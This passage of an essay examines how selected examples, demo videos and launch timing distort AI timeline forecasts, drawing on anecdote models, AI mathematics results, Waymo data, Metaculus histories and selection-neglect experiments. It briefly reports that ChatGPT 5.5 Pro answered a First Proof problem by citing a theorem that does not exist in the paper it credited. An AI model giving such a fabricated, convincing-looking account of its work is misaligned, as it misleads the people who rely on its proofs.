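Di Tillio and colleagues assume that the researcher only wants the evaluator to say yes. A developer might have a more moderate aim, such as giving outsiders a broadly accurate idea of its system that is slightly more favorable than the one they would have reached alone. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) shows that even such a slight difference can lead someone to choose extreme examples.

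In their model, a sender holds n true anecdotes about the state of the world, each equal to the truth plus random noise, and can pass on exactly one. The receiver hears it and takes an action. Each wants the action to equal the truth plus a personal preference, so their ideal actions differ by a fixed amount. The sender can't invent anecdotes. The receiver knows how many the sender has and which way the sender leans.

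Suppose the sender starts by passing on the most typical anecdote, and the receiver takes it at face value. The sender then sees that a slightly rosier anecdote would bring the receiver's action closer to the sender's ideal. The receiver expects this and subtracts the bias. Now a typical anecdote would make the receiver too pessimistic, so the sender has to choose a rosier one just to offset the subtraction, and a still rosier one to gain anything. The receiver then subtracts more, and so on.

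The process stops when the sender runs short of anecdotes. In equilibrium the sender aims at a point r above the truth and sends whichever anecdote lies closest to it. The anecdotes sent this way are above the truth by δ on average, and the receiver subtracts δ. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the two settle where

r − δ = the difference between the sender's and the receiver's preferences.

The available anecdotes must fall short of the sender's target by exactly the amount of the disagreement. If the sender has only a few anecdotes, this can happen near the middle of the range. With thousands, there is almost always one very close to any target near the middle, so a gap appears only far out in the tail, where anecdotes are scarce. A sender with many anecdotes therefore sends one close to the most extreme, even though they also have one that would reveal the truth almost exactly.

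The receiver's estimate is right on average because they subtract the right amount, but they lose some precision, and how much depends on the tails of the noise distribution. With normal noise, the most extreme of very many anecdotes is still precise after correction, so a biased expert with enough anecdotes is a better source than a like-minded friend with a few. With Laplace noise, which has exponential tails on both sides, the corrected extreme has a variance of about 1.64 however many anecdotes the expert has. A friend who knows the truth and picks the closer of two anecdotes achieves a variance of 0.5, so the friend is the better source here.

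The sender loses too, because both sides would prefer the typical anecdote, but the sender cannot credibly promise to send it after seeing the alternatives. Haghtalab and colleagues find that if the sender can commit to a rule beforehand, the best rule is to minimise the variance of what they send. With common noise distributions and many anecdotes, that means sending the most representative one. DeepMind followed a rule of this type when it printed the first three captions that Gato produced for each photograph. A developer that follows such a rule gives up some impressive examples, but outsiders can believe the ones it does show.

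The model assumes that the receiver knows how many examples the sender chose from. Viewers of the DALL-E 2 gallery knew the direction of OpenAI's bias but not how many pictures it had chosen from, so they couldn't know how much to correct for it. A real viewer would therefore probably lose more than the model implies.

### Failures that critics choose

The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to make a system look bad. In the anecdotes model, a sender whose preference lies far above the receiver's sends the highest anecdote, and one whose preference lies far below sends the lowest. Developers and critics can therefore both be truthful and still leave the public with only extreme examples.

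The worked example is symmetrical, because the strong system fails as often as the weak one succeeds. Six failures in six random tries would favour "weak" by 4,096 to 1. Six failures picked from 20 tries favour it by about 5 to 1, and six picked from 60 by about 1.01 to 1. If the number of tries is equally likely to be 6, 20 or 60, the ratio is 1.9, and a forecaster who started at 25% for short timelines should move down to about 22%. If a developer publishes six successes and a critic publishes six failures from separate tries, the two ratios cancel and the forecast should return to 25%.

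A gallery of successes is good evidence against the view that a system almost never succeeds, and a list of blunders is good evidence against the view that it almost never fails. For example, finding at least one mistake in 100 tries favours a failure rate of 20% over a claimed rate of one in a thousand by about 10 to 1. That can be decisive for a use in which one mistake is too many. But timelines usually depend on the wide range between the extremes, and a forecaster can't use either collection to work out where in that range the system lies.

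When quality is graded, a critic's worst example and a developer's best can differ in how informative they are. Di Tillio and colleagues show that their results have mirror images for the lowest draws. If a system's outputs never fall below a certain quality but a few are far better by luck, the critic's worst example is much more informative than the developer's best, as the second row of the table of spreads shows. The developer's best example is more informative if quality has a ceiling and a long lower tail of blunders. Either way, the forecaster needs to know roughly how many outputs the critic or the developer looked through.

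Once a system has many users, a few chosen examples are especially weak evidence of how often it fails. If only one in 100,000 of the first 3 million DALL-E 2 images had been a ridiculous failure, users would still have had about 30 to share. Six such failures posted on social media, or six masterpieces, would have been compatible with almost any error rate.

Marcus's example against Gato was a photograph of a pitcher for which two of the three captions were wrong. He picked it because it was bad, but it came from a published set of ten photographs with three captions each, so a reader can allow for the choice. If Gato had made errors independently in only 1% of captions, the chance of two or more errors among the 30 would have been about 4%. The example was therefore good evidence that Gato's error rate was higher than 1%.

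## When is a single success enough?

For some kinds of work, the error rate hardly matters. If a chemist tests 10,000 compounds and finds one that cures a disease, the cure is just as valuable however the other 9,999 turned out. One success is enough in a discovery task like this, provided that someone can verify it. Flying passengers is a reliability task, so one good landing is worth very little, because passengers need to know how rarely landings go wrong.

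Longer jobs are harder to complete reliably. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and a system gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the job 0.9^20 ≈ 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the job 82% of the time, and it would need about 99.5% per step to reach 90%. A video of one completed job would look the same in all three cases.

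If a supervisor could spot every failed step and have the system retry it once, the 90% system would fail a step only when both tries failed, which is 1% of the time. It would then complete 82% of its jobs instead of 12%. How low an error rate a system needs therefore depends partly on how easily someone can tell its successes from its failures, and in mathematics a computer can often do this.

### Two results from late 2026

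On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released an answer to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem is about Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator moves the points of such a space in a regular way, without stretching any of them by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator maps some closed subspace, other than the whole space and the point zero, into itself. A single counterexample is enough to show that the answer is no, and an internal Claude model constructed one.

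The other result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to find whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst cases always need exponential time (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

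Both results come with proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and rules. Selecting a proof from many attempts can't make it false, because Lean checks the proof itself. A referee who misses the flaw in 1% of bad proofs has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of a hundred bad proofs, so a long search followed by a weak check tends to produce errors that look like successes. Lean accepts practically no bad proofs, so this chance stays negligible however many attempts the developer discarded.

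Lean can't establish that the statement it checked is the one mathematicians meant, so someone has to read the statement. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of Anthropic's proof, which passed three separate proof checkers. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, which mattered because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s.

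Whether a problem counts as solved can depend on how it is worded. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an AI agent's work on an Erdős problem that involves the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under another, and the problem is still open under a third.

A theorem can also be true and have no direct practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation still matters to theorists, because many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was true.

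### What a correct proof leaves open

Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) frames the question of AI's mathematical ability as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. A checked proof shows that the result is correct, but a reader still needs to know the expense, the supervision and the success rate to judge the AI's ability.

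Anthropic reports that its model found the core algorithm for the 3-SAT result with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. It doesn't say how many other runs there were, if any, or how many other famous problems the model may have failed to solve.

Sometimes people do steer the model. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported that a staff member had asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. The model failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from a previous bound of 41.6%. Anthropic published detailed transcripts and says the model reached this result "after some encouraging prompts".

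The episode is awkward to score. A strict count would record one failure, because nobody had asked for the result that the model found.

### How many problems did the models try?

Several groups have now published denominators for AI mathematics. They differ enormously.

| Problems | Number tried | Number solved |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof, June 2026: solved but unpublished research problems | 10 | 7 by at least one of four systems |
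| First Proof, October 2026: the same type | 10 | 9 by the best of five systems, all 10 by at least one |
| OpenAI's release of October 2026: open problems from most areas of mathematics | About 4,000 | 372 at least partly, about 234 of them fully |
| Erdős statements already written in Lean | 353 | 9 |
| Difficult open Erdős conjectures, one attempt each | 68 | 2 |
| The same conjectures, with extra attempts and larger budgets | 68 | 5 |

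In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but never published. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted the first round of ten questions (*First Proof*, 2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions, but nobody graded the attempts or verified that the AI had worked alone.

The second round was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, allowed 24 hours without human help, and sent each anonymised answer to two or three expert referees. They also published the failures. On one geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. Such an answer can look convincing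 to a non-expert, and it would not appear in a showcase.

First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in the October round for $36, or about $5 each. ProofCouncil, an academic system that makes many calls to Astra and other models, solved nine for $1,888, so its two additional solutions cost over $900 each. Both systems solved two more problems than their counterparts had in June. A system built on a model with freely downloadable weights solved none and cost about $2,000.

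The organisers had also introduced negative marks to encourage systems to decline a problem rather than answer it wrongly. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. It still got two wrong despite its caution, though five answers are too few to say much about its judgment.

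These problems all had known proofs of at most 12 pages. Open problems may have no short proof, and the success rates on them are much lower. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. The model received 4,000 problems and solved 372 of them (about 9%) at least in part, and about 6% in full. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

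A problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. Sawhney and Sellke, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that on the Erdős list the word roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched for a published solution and didn't find one. They list ten such problems whose published solutions were found later.

Bloom had picked the 68 conjectures in the table for their difficulty. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom then spent much more on the same model, GPT-6 Astra. Over all attempts, it solved five conjectures for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures solved none of them. As with DALL-E 2's pictures, the average success rate didn't show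 that some items nearly always worked and many never did.

One of the five solutions shows that a model can make a notable discovery without being reliable. The first problem on the list dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture during the benchmark run itself, but this cost $405, which was over the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom rightly left it out of the 3%, since a fair comparison between models needs a fixed budget. The disproof is valid regardless of its cost, and for mathematicians it was perhaps the most notable result of the run.

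### Why a filmed trip can't show that a car is safe

Driving is a reliability task with rare failures, so measuring them takes a very large sample. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

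Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars would then have 0.54. With either driver, more than 99.99% of ten-mile trips would pass without an injury crash. A film of one safe trip would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.00002 in favour of the safer driver, even if Waymo had picked the trip at random. About 940,000 miles without an injury crash would favour the safer driver by 10 to 1. Over 270 million miles, human drivers would have about 810 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 146, a difference far too large to be luck.

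The comparison is open to question because Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable and how many of their minor crashes go unreported. An average can also hide problems in unusual situations. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. The regulator did not need to know the rate of such failures before acting, because a few were enough to show that a hazard existed.

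### When the event didn't happen as shown

An unedited film of a car trip would at least record something that happened. In December 2023, Google published *Hands-on with Gemini*, a video in which its new model appeared to watch a person's hands and comment aloud as the person drew a duck, shuffled cups with a ball under one of them, and played rock, paper, scissors.

No such live conversation had taken place. Google told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that it had made the video "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". In a note under the video, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but it didn't mention the still images. In a post for developers, *How it's Made*, Google published prompts of the kind it had used. For rock, paper, scissors, the model received photographs of the three hand positions together and a hint that the person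 was playing a game. In the video, it seemed to recognize the game from the moving hand alone.

Oriol Vinyals, a senior Google DeepMind researcher, defended the video, saying that the prompts and outputs were real and that it illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. He was partly right, since recognising the game from three photographs was a real ability. But a forecaster using the video to judge when AI could follow live events would have recorded the wrong date. Google released live camera conversations with Gemini to the public in 2025.

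Correcting for the number of attempts could not have fixed this error, because the correction assumes that the displayed success occurred. This kind of error is much less likely with a Lean proof, since anyone can run it again.

### Patel's change of forecast

AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 has already changed some people's timelines. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

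Patel's examples are outstanding successes, but they are hard to dismiss as lucky picks. In 2023, by Patel's account, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In the autumn of 2026, a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Discarded attempts do little to weaken this success as evidence against the view that it was almost impossible, as the calculation for rare successes showed. The First Proof scores, which include the failures, rose over the same period.

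Patel then argues that a system that tries a huge number of ideas and combines findings from neighbouring fields could be even more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that measurably improve their models. On this view, much of AI research is a discovery task, because one better training method makes up for many failed experiments.

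Patel also cites evidence that bears on the forecast more directly than any theorem does. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. This evidence too is limited to well-scoped tasks.

The first objection is that the theorems don't demonstrate every ability that research needs. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This answer works if AI research mostly consists of problems that someone has already defined. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the critic Cindy Wu objects that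 most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Such measures are useful, but they are weaker checks than Lean. Suppose a system tests 100 changes to a training method, none of which helps, and each measurement is noisy. The best of the 100 will look better than the original by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. Treating that result as a real improvement would repeat the mistake of the programmer in PaLM's joke, who tried 10,000 random seeds. Rerunning the experiment would show that the result was luck, but large training runs are expensive to repeat.

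The forecast for every field also depends on automated AI research leading to AI that can do everything else. Patel concedes that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". He expects automated AI research to close that gap by producing more general systems. Someone who gave a 70% chance to AI research being automated in time, and a 70% chance to general ability following from it by 2030, would give both happening a chance of about 49%. AI's success in mathematics is good evidence that AI research will be automated, but much weaker evidence that general ability will follow.

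*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) shows that two informed people still disagreed widely in late November. Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

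## Did forecasters allow for selection and timing in spring 2022?

Patel published reasons for a change of forecast in 2026, but most of the people who changed theirs in spring 2022 left only a number on Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions into a community date. Gato led one forecaster to move from 2034 to 2026 on the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). The question asks when a single system will pass four tests, in conversation, ambiguous sentences, school mathematics and an Atari game.

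On 12 April 2022, Leong (2022) reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the Metaculus community's predicted date for AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036. PaLM had been announced eight days before the report, and DALL-E 2 six days before.

| When | Community date |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Start of April 2022 | About 2042 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
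| 18 April 2022 | 2033 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |

The table also shows that the community date moved later by 15 years between August 2020 and October 2021, although AI systems did not get worse. One of Leong's readers wondered whether forecasters had been waiting for GPT-4, had been discouraged when OpenAI didn't announce it, and then treated PaLM as its equivalent. If so, the timing of announcements moved the community date in both directions.

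Scott Alexander also found the April fall puzzling. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called it the "sharpest correction" in the question's history and linked it to three events: DALL-E 2, PaLM, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind paper on getting better models from the same computing power. None of them seemed a bigger step than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and Alexander could think of four or five equally exciting things in the past decade. Yet forecasters had cut their estimate of the remaining time from about 20 years to about 10. Halving the estimate after every such event would soon leave almost no time, since four halvings reduce 160 years to 10.

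The question is also narrower than its usual label, "AGI", suggests. Ryan Carey commented under Leong's post that AI had already almost solved the four tasks, and that a system that passed all four could still be far from automating all human work. A six-year change in the forecast for this question therefore needn't mean that anyone's forecast for advanced AI moved by six years.

### New forecasters or changed minds?

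Another reader, Basil Halperin, pointed out that a community date can fall because existing forecasters change their minds or because new forecasters with shorter timelines join. The number of forecasters on the question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and by another reader's count about 60 of the newcomers had arrived in the last few days.

If Metaculus simply averaged everyone's probabilities, the 70 newcomers, a fifth of the total, could hardly have caused the whole fall. Even if all of them had been certain of a date before 2036, the community date would have reached 2036 only if the original forecasters already gave such a date about a 38% chance.

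But Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight. One user's rule of thumb was that the number of new predictions needed to shift a community date substantially is about the square root of the number of forecasters, or 17 to 18 for a question with 298 forecasters. There were about four times that many newcomers, so they could have caused the whole fall even if none of the original 284 forecasters changed their predictions. A few dozen of the original forecasters could also have caused it by changing theirs, while the newcomers held average views.

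The published date and the number of forecasters are consistent with both accounts. We would need each person's forecasts from before and after the launches to tell the accounts apart, and the public chart didn't show them.

The difference matters because forecasts depend heavily on who makes them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, while the experts gave 2046. That 14-year gap is more than twice the fall that Leong reported, and it involves no new evidence.

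Metaculus' best forecasters had short timelines by the summer of 2022, which is evidence that such timelines weren't limited to excitable newcomers. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked Metaculus users to guess what date these forecasters would give for the first AGI. When the question closed on 26 April, the crowd's guess was May 2035, with only a 25% chance of a date before May 2031. On 1 July the best forecasters gave an earlier date, June 2030. Without a matching figure for March, nobody can tell whether PaLM and DALL-E 2 had changed their forecasts, whether Gato had, or whether the forecasters had expected AGI this soon all along.

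A LessWrong post could also have moved the date by drawing attention to AI risk. At the start of April, Yudkowsky wrote there that AI would probably kill everyone, and fairly soon. Alexander noted that many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, and that the post had frightened people even though it contained little new about timelines. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt one another's conclusions until one person's judgment looks like the agreement of many.

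A blogger recorded in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) how the community date moved after Alexander's post of 18 April. At about two o'clock the next afternoon, the date was November 2032. By 4:42 it was 14 June 2032, and by the early morning of 21 April it was 30 January 2032. The date had moved more than nine months earlier in under two days, when PaLM and DALL-E 2 had already been out for two weeks.

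This is the best sign that publicity was moving the forecast, but it doesn't prove that the new forecasts were foolish, because someone who first heard of PaLM on 19 April had still learned something. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the date of their update as the date of a new advance.

### A decline that may have begun in 2021

The launches can't explain a fall in predicted dates that happened before them. A comment on Chris_Leong's (2023) *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* included a chart of individual predictions on a harder Metaculus question about AGI. Gwern, who later judged Alexander's bet, saw an upside-down V in it, with the predicted dates drifting later throughout 2021, then turning around in about December and falling steeply. Gwern could have understood a turn in February 2022 or later, when there were many releases that might explain it, but knew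 of nothing pivotal in December.

Another reader replied that the data were too noisy to pin down the month, since some predictions made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. The reader also suggested chain-of-thought prompting as a possible cause. This technique, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning step by step, was starting to attract notice at about that time.

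The noise makes it easy to find a pattern. A straight line through all the predictions gave October 2025 as the date when AGI would be forecast to arrive that same day. Using only the predictions made since the start of 2022 moved that date two years earlier, to Halloween 2023.

The pattern is similar for the easier question. Its community date peaked at 2047 in October 2021 and had fallen to about 2042 just before the PaLM announcement. About five years of the 11-year fall from the peak to 12 April therefore came before any of the three launches and can't be credited to PaLM or DALL-E 2. Part of this earlier fall may be chance, because the months after a peak are bound to look like a decline.

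### Three launches in six weeks

PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato appeared within six weeks, a pace of 26 launches a year. That figure reflects another form of selection, since people noticed those six weeks because they had so many launches.

Suppose the leading laboratories announce six major systems a year, at times independent of one another. The chance of three or more announcements in a six-week period chosen in advance is about 3%, but the chance that a year contains at least one six-week period with three or more is about 44%. A burst like that of spring 2022 would therefore be fairly ordinary even if the pace of research never changed.

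Real announcements probably cluster more than that. Conferences impose shared deadlines, and the 2022 deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was in mid-May. Laboratories also have reason to publish before a rival they expect to release something similar, or soon after a rival publishes, to show that they are keeping up. Some of the launches in a burst would otherwise have come a few months later, so a quieter period should often follow.

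Laboratories also announce results well after finishing the work. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A forecaster who lengthened their timelines during those seven months because GPT-4 had not appeared would have been reacting to OpenAI's release schedule. Forecasters can allow for a roughly constant delay, but a change in the delay looks just like a change in the speed of research. If laboratories cut the usual delay from nine months to three, outsiders would see six extra months of work arrive in a short time, even though research had not sped up.

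The three systems also had causes in common. All three teams trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and two of the teams had the same parent company. If this kind of training works well, it will tend to produce several impressive systems, so the second and third will be less surprising than the first.

Suppose the approach has a 0.7 chance of working well if timelines are short and a 0.4 chance if they are long. A launch is impressive with probability 0.9 if the approach works well and 0.3 if it doesn't. One impressive launch then has a likelihood ratio of

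(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.54 ≈ 1.33.

A forecaster who treated three launches as independent would multiply 1.33 by itself twice and get 2.37, which would raise a 25% chance of short timelines to 44%. The correct calculation allows for the shared cause:

(0.7 × 0.9³ + 0.3 × 0.3³) / (0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.3³) ≈ 1.68.

That raises a 25% probability to only 36%. The ratio cannot exceed 1.75, however many impressive launches there are. A perfect test of a single system has the same ceiling.

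### What people do with results they cannot see

Selection neglect means treating a selected sample as if it were random. Economists have measured how common it is in experiments where, unlike viewers of an AI launch, they knew exactly what had been left out.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, had a computer draw six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if it had fewer than three to show. Everyone had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

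In one round, a participant saw 150 first and guessed high. The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the participant should have counted each as 70, the average of 50, 70 and 90. The best estimate was therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Someone who averaged only the four visible numbers would have said 130.

The median answer among the 74 participants given this problem was 120. A control group of 40 saw the same four numbers with the two 70s written out, and their median answer was 110, so the arithmetic wasn't what made the problem difficult.

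People differed widely in how much they corrected, so the median of 120 doesn't mean that most of them made half of the correction. Of the 224 people in this group and two similar ones, about a third corrected fully or almost fully, 51 ignored the missing numbers entirely or almost entirely, and most of the others were inconsistent from one round to the next. People didn't improve over six rounds of practice, even though they learned the true average after each round. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many participants had not thought of them.

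López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much people knew about the selection. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before the next draw. It showed every red ball it drew but only one in ten of the blue ones, and the participant guessed how many red balls the urn held.

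This rule makes every urn look redder than it is. With 40 red balls, five draws produce on average two red balls, all visible, and three blue ones, of which 0.3 are visible. About 87% of the visible balls are therefore red. Even with only 10 red balls, about half of the visible balls are red.

There were three groups of 62 students. The group that knew the rule guessed the highest figure, 60 red balls, 31.3% of the time, close to the true rate of one in three. The group that knew only that some draws would stay hidden chose it 53.1% of the time, and the group that heard nothing about hidden draws chose it 56.6% of the time. Knowing about the selection therefore helped very little unless people also knew how it worked.

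Students who knew the rule could easily correct for it. Every red ball was visible, so they could count the red balls and divide by five, the number of draws. That probably explains why they did better than many of Enke's participants, who also knew their rule but had to remember the missing numbers, work out a typical value for them and include it in an average.

The groups that didn't know the rule were no less confident than the group that did, and all three grew more confident as the rounds went on. The groups that didn't know the rule had reason to be suspicious, because many participants saw almost nothing but red balls from an urn that could hold at most 60 of them. The results also give little reason to expect skilled forecasters to do better, since training in statistics made no difference and the most reflective students treated the sample as random more consistently than the others.

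Viewers of the DALL-E 2 gallery knew that OpenAI had selected the pictures but not from how many, much like the students who knew only that some draws were hidden. The experiments make it likely that many others took the examples roughly at face value, but they can't show how much of the six-year fall resulted from this, because the participants were not judging AI systems and the launches also came with real test scores.

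### The reasons that two forecasters gave

Two well-known forecasters explained in detail why they shortened their timelines in 2022, and developers' demonstrations played only a small part in either account.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had written a long report in 2020 that estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, using the human brain as a guide. In the summer of 2022 Cotra's median date moved from 2050 to about 2040, and the probability of such AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. Cotra worked out the likelihood ratio that this implied:

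(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.05.

Cotra listed the reasons roughly in order of importance. First, the report had assumed that transformative AI would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but Cotra now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because this would speed up everything else. Second, such a system might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would make it much cheaper to train. Cotra also thought it more likely than before that simply enlarging language models would work, and allowed for investment growing as AI became profitable.

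Cotra gave two observations about recent progress only after these reasons. AI systems had kept improving with scale, as Cotra had already expected in the report, and scores on some benchmarks, which Cotra specified were not cherry-picked, had risen faster than forecasters predicted. The last reason corrected the report's estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

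Most of the factor of three therefore came from rethinking the problem. Cotra admitted not having followed particular new abilities closely and said that no sudden change of view had prompted the post. PaLM's jokes were not among the listed reasons, so they had little influence, if any.

Chinchilla, which Alexander had named as a possible cause of the Metaculus fall, pushed Cotra's estimate toward later dates. Cotra's method started with a model of roughly the brain's size and estimated how much data it would take to train it. Chinchilla implied that a model of a given size needs more data than people had thought, so training would take more compute. A reader objected that a way to get good results with less compute must bring AI closer. Cotra answered that Chinchilla shortens timelines if one holds the level of performance fixed but lengthens them if one holds the model's size fixed. Two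 careful forecasters can therefore move in opposite directions on the same launch or paper.

Matthew Barnett's case is useful because it has a clear before and after. On 9 April 2022, five days after PaLM was announced and three days after DALL-E 2 was, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They were responding to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away, which they thought was strongly overstated. The two launches had excited others but evidently had not persuaded Barnett and Besiroglu that timelines were that short.

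Barnett changed position in December, in *Updating my AI timelines*. The first reason Barnett gave was personal experience with language models, including ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released. Barnett had expected long chains of reasoning, in which one mistake can ruin the answer, to be a serious obstacle, but now thought they were about as hard as summarising a document.

This evidence is better than a gallery, because a person who types their own questions also sees the bad answers. But it is still partly selected, since Barnett also mentioned many impressive results that other people had posted on Twitter.

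Barnett didn't think ChatGPT had major new abilities, and attributed the update to earlier ignorance, having tried GPT-3 without finding prompts that showed what it could do. One reader disagreed, having asked an earlier version, text-davinci-002, whether a window would still have broken if only one of two people had thrown a rock at it. That version answered with nonsense about half the time, whereas ChatGPT did well. If Barnett was right, the models had already had the ability for some time when Barnett discovered it in December 2022.

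Barnett's other reasons had little to do with any example. Barnett had built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, thought more about AI speeding up AI research, and come to expect larger training budgets. Barnett also expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years, down from 20. The resulting median was 2047 for a demanding milestone, which was the world economy growing by more than 30% in a year or something equally significant. Barnett would have bet weakly on a date before 2039 if there were no coordinated slowdown or catastrophe.

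Barnett's list also included the fact that almost everyone else was moving to shorter timelines. Barnett tried to allow for a bandwagon effect and still thought a substantial change was right. Cotra had described a similar pressure, having heard for two years from people who thought the report's timelines were too long and hardly ever from anyone who thought they were too short. Other people's forecasts are evidence when they rest on information the forecaster doesn't have. But if a hundred people shortened their timelines because of the same three launches, a forecaster who has already taken those launches into account should learn very little from their forecasts.

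## Did measured progress support the shorter forecasts?

PaLM's launch included test scores as well as joke explanations, so forecasters could check whether the model was better than they should have expected. Lukas Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) did this soon after the launch by comparing PaLM with the trend set by GPT-3 and its smaller versions.

### PaLM and the GPT-3 curve

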